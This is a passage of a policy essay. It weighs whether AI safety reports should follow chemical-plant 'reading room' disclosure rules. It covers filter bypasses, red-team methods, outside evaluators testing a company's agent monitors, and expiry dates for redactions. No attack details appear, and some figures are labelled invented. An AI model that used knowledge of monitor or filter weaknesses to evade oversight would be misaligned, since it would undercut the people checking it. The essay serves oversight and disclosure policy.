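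Details of the 30 software flaws should therefore go to the people who maintain the software and the officials who coordinate repairs, while the public gets a count by severity. Only the developer, officials and any evaluators checking the repair should have details of the two ways around the filter. Most of this information can be published once the problems are fixed.

The methods are harder to deal with because there may be nothing to fix. They might work on other companies' models, including downloadable models that can't be recalled. But if nobody outside the company sees the methods, nobody can check whether the testers tried hard enough, and a weak test would make the model look safer than it is. Showing the methods to vetted researchers is a reasonable compromise. They could rerun the test and publish whether they got a similar score without revealing the methods.

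Secrecy carries its own risk because, as Bostrom points out, an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. A company that publishes a full report with one conspicuous omission may draw attention to what it left out. If every company withheld the same standard list of fields, the omissions would reveal less than a redaction that appears in only one report.

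### AI has no neighbours

The chemical rules give people extra access to information about plants near their home or work. The most dangerous AI misuse has no comparable location, because the model may run in one country while its user lives in another and the victims in a third.

EPA and the Justice Department's draft rule defined a member of the public as someone in the United States, and a commenter objected that this would shut out Americans abroad. The agencies dropped the definition but kept the required reading rooms in the United States, since the vast majority of people at risk from the plants lived there. An AI regulator in California couldn't say that the vast majority of people at risk from a Californian model live in the United States.

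A person's job could replace their home address as the test for extra access. Someone who runs a hospital's network would get more detail on cyberattacks, and someone who screens orders for synthetic DNA would get more on biological misuse. This would reach many people who can act on the information, but it would leave out ordinary people, who qualified under the chemical rules just by living nearby.

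The local emergency planning committee also has no obvious equivalent for AI. Many of the committees were inactive, but where they worked, residents had someone nearby to ask. National cybersecurity agencies and industry groups that share security warnings could do part of the job for hospitals or banks, but worried members of the public would have nowhere similar to go.

The public also has less power to remove the danger from AI. Neighbours who persuade a waterworks to replace its chlorine remove the danger from chlorine there, but if the public persuades one AI developer to hold back a model, another developer may soon have one with the same abilities. Public pressure is still useful because it can lead companies to improve their safeguards or test more carefully.

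### Few companies and fast updates

The limit of ten plants a month slows down anyone collecting the scenarios because there are thousands of plants. A reader allowed ten reports a month could read reports from twelve AI developers in two months, so an AI version of the rule would have to restrict the kind of detail people can see instead of the number of reports they can read.

An AI risk report also goes out of date much sooner than a chemical plant's plan, which can last five years. An AI developer that replaced its main model every three months would go through 20 models in that time. A reader who waited six weeks for an appointment would miss almost half of the three months in which the report described the current model.

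Charnock and colleagues note that between releases, developers frequently deploy new models internally, give them access to more tools and change how they monitor them. They therefore want outside evaluators to stay at the company continuously rather than visit occasionally. They compare this with nuclear power, where the US regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant.

### AI agents make tedious work cheap

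In 2000 the Department of Justice and EPA relied partly on the effort and skill it took to assemble scattered data.

AI agents, which can search, read and sort documents with little supervision, weaken that protection. There seems to be no published measurement of how much they would help with this task, so the figures below are invented. Suppose twelve developers each publish 20 safety documents a year, and a skilled analyst takes half an hour to extract the useful facts from each document. The analyst would need 120 hours, or three working weeks. If an agent can do the same work for 50 cents a document, the job costs $120 and could be finished the same day.

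Handwritten notes are hardly more of an obstacle. If 50 people each visited a reading room once and photographed their notes, an AI agent could combine them into a searchable table almost as soon as the photographs arrived.

An AI agent can't show a passport at a reading room, though, so rules that require a person to appear still work. Rules that rely on tedium no longer do, which strengthens the case for checking identity and weakens the case for keeping the material on paper. Anything open to supervised reading must also be safe enough to leak, because a group of readers could quickly put the pieces together.

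The same agents would help honest readers. A small campaign group could use them to compare every developer's safeguards for the price of a meal, a task that would once have taken a paid researcher weeks. Scattering information across many documents therefore no longer protects much, but it also harms public understanding less than it did in 2000.

### The case for copying the chemical model

The chemical model would let members of the public read restricted documents without being experts or giving a reason, a right they don't have under current AI laws. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* accepts that companies will decide what to publish about internal models until the risks of disclosure are clearer. Under a chemical-style rule, a public body would instead choose which fields to restrict, and every company would have to follow the same list.

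A common rule for redactions would make gaps in the reports easier to interpret. When each developer makes its own redactions, a reader can't tell whether a missing result is dangerous to publish or merely embarrassing to the company. If the rule requires every developer to report how well its filter works, a company with a poor filter can't leave that figure out.

The 1999 Act's distinction between facts and documents would also be useful. An AI official could tell a legislature that a company's filter misses almost a third of requests in one category without releasing the test prompts that revealed the problem.

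Experts have already done something like supervised reading at AI companies. In March 2026 a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company hadn't known about. In July and August METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident.

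Charnock and colleagues argue that sensitive material is easier to protect on the company's premises, where evaluators can use company laptops and the company can limit what they take away. They also cite Apollo Research, another evaluation group, which argues that the kind of training data evaluators need to sample is mainly a concern when companies share it in bulk. Congress reasoned the same way when it allowed the public a limited number of paper scenarios but not the database.

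These visits show that a company can let outsiders read sensitive material, but they don't show that it could safely admit anyone with a passport. METR's evaluators were specialists whom the companies had agreed to host. The argument for letting the public read is strongest for the middle layer of information, such as how well a safeguard performs, and weak for methods and flaws.

### Disclosure in name only?

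The first argument against copying the model is that the reading rooms recorded only about a dozen visits a year. A company or government could cite a reading room as proof of openness while knowing that almost nobody would come.

The chemical industry's reaction in 2000 fits this criticism. After the public hearing on the proposed rule, Jim Solyst of the Chemical Manufacturers Association told EHS Today, a trade magazine for safety managers, "We have no problems with the proposal." Critics said the plan would be useless to most people near the plants, because the website would name neither the chemical nor the site. Companies would probably have objected more if they had expected the rule to leave many of their neighbours well informed. Their approval doesn't prove that the rule was weak, though, because they also had their own reasons to worry about terrorism.

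AI reports could make the problem worse, because a table of filter results needs more explaining than a warning that a toxic cloud might travel three miles. The company would also know much more than any visitor, and a visitor who doubted the figures couldn't rerun the test.

Officials might also become too cautious, as some did under the 1999 Act. An emergency planner who isn't sure which facts about a filter are secret might say nothing.

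Defenders of the reading-room model could reasonably reply that a single reporter could inform millions of people, even if few people visit. They could also point out that AI attracts far more attention than a typical fertiliser warehouse, and that specialist reporters might read every report because there are only a few developers to cover. Both replies are uncertain, because interest in the chemical reading rooms was also higher at the start and then faded.

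A company might also behave better simply because someone could read its report. The drinking-water studies give only limited support for this, because the suppliers that improved had to do more than provide a report on request.

On this evidence, copying the chemical plant rules exactly would probably do little for the public. But much of their weakness comes from the need to travel, the use of paper and the lack of publicity, all of which an AI version could avoid.

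### Reading remotely under supervision

Online access to documents can now be monitored, although in 2000 the Department of Justice considered the Internet "incompatible with monitored dissemination." *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* proposes that evaluators see sensitive safeguards in a controlled environment, where their access is recorded, limited in time and restricted to what they need. A simpler version could let members of the public read the middle layer of a report from home after proving their identity online.

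Remote reading would remove most of the travel, but readers could photograph the screen. The regulator could discourage this by making tiny differences in each reader's copy, so that it could trace a leaked page to one person, though a reader could still retype the figures. The chemical rule already allows handwritten notes, so remote reading might weaken security only slightly for material that would do little harm if it leaked slowly. The loss of security might be unacceptable for methods or unfixed flaws.

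Privacy would need more attention than it did with paper sign-in sheets, because whoever runs an online system can search its records by name in seconds. A public body should run the logins. If a developer ran them, it could see which reporters were reading about the company and perhaps guess what they were working on. That public body could delete the records after a few months unless a court ordered it to keep them.

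### Publishing the number of readers

EPA reports on the use of its reading rooms only about every three years. An AI regulator should publish quarterly figures on how many people applied for access, how many it refused, how long applicants waited and how many reports they opened. It could break the figures down by broad groups, such as reporters and researchers, without naming anyone.

A low count should also have consequences. For example, if fewer than 100 people used the service in a quarter, the rule could require the regulator to simplify the identity check, advertise the service or move some of the material to open publication. The regulator should count people instead of visits, because campaigners could inflate the number of visits by logging in repeatedly. The threshold of 100 is arbitrary, but even a rough trigger would be better than letting a service stay almost empty for 20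 years.

### Expiry dates for secrets

The 1999 Act's restrictions would have lapsed after a year if the government had done nothing. An AI rule could similarly let the restriction on each withheld item lapse unless the government acts.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes four levels of disclosure: public, public with redactions, controlled access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release. Under delayed release, researchers immediately announce that they are withholding something and why, then publish it when the risk has fallen. Every restriction has a date or condition for reconsidering it.

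An expiry date alone doesn't settle what should happen if everyone forgets about it. Automatic release would be sensible for a safeguard that the company has already replaced but reckless for a method that still works. The invented report might use these rules:

| Withheld item | When to reconsider | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| How well a safeguard works | When the company replaces it, or after six months | It becomes public |
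| Filter thresholds | When the company replaces the filter | Vetted researchers keep access; the public doesn't get it |
| Damage scenario | After six months | Officials must publish a summary |
| Testers' methods | Every six months | They stay restricted, and the regulator must publish a reason |
| Unfixed software flaw | After a fix, or after 90 days | An outside reviewer decides within two weeks |

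The six months are a guess. They are short compared with the chemical rules, but a developer could release two models in that time.

### Someone independent to check what is missing

Readers also need to know whether a company has withheld the right things. Navaie proposes a committee for each restriction, with at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer from outside the study and an outside expert. The members would have to explain who could misuse the material, how much harm that might do, whether redaction or controlled access would be enough, which disclosure level they had chosen and when they would reconsider it. They shouldn't approve the restriction if any part of this explanation was missing.

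The committee would then sign a public log giving the type of material it had withheld, but not the contents. Anyone could challenge the decision, and at least half of the committee hearing the challenge would have to be new members. This challenge process is much stronger than anything in the chemical rule, which gives the public no simple way to argue that a particular field is no longer dangerous to publish.

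Navaie designed the system for research papers, and it has a weakness when companies use it. A company's own safety team may replace the outside expert when the necessary knowledge is proprietary, though more serious safety claims still need a named external reviewer. The people who would be embarrassed by a finding could therefore have a large say in whether to hide it. Letting the regulator appoint most of the committee would be safer.

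Charnock and colleagues suggest a check that would be easier to run. Outside evaluators with access similar to that of employees would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could redact sensitive information first, but only under narrow rules. The evaluators would then state whether the redactions affected their conclusions. A reader might learn, for example, that the company had removed two pages of test methods but that the remaining text gave a fair picture of the danger.

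That statement would be worth little if the evaluators depended on the company's goodwill. Charnock and colleagues recommend agreeing on access and independence in advance, and acknowledge that evaluators who stay at a company for a long time may become too close to it. They suggest that the evaluators' colleagues outside the company periodically review the findings.

Companies and evaluators may also keep quiet because they fear being sued. Participants at the risk-modelling workshop thought legal protection could encourage people to report a danger before anyone had fixed it. The protection should cover only the act of reporting. If it also covered the underlying conduct, a company could escape responsibility for a dangerous model by describing it first.
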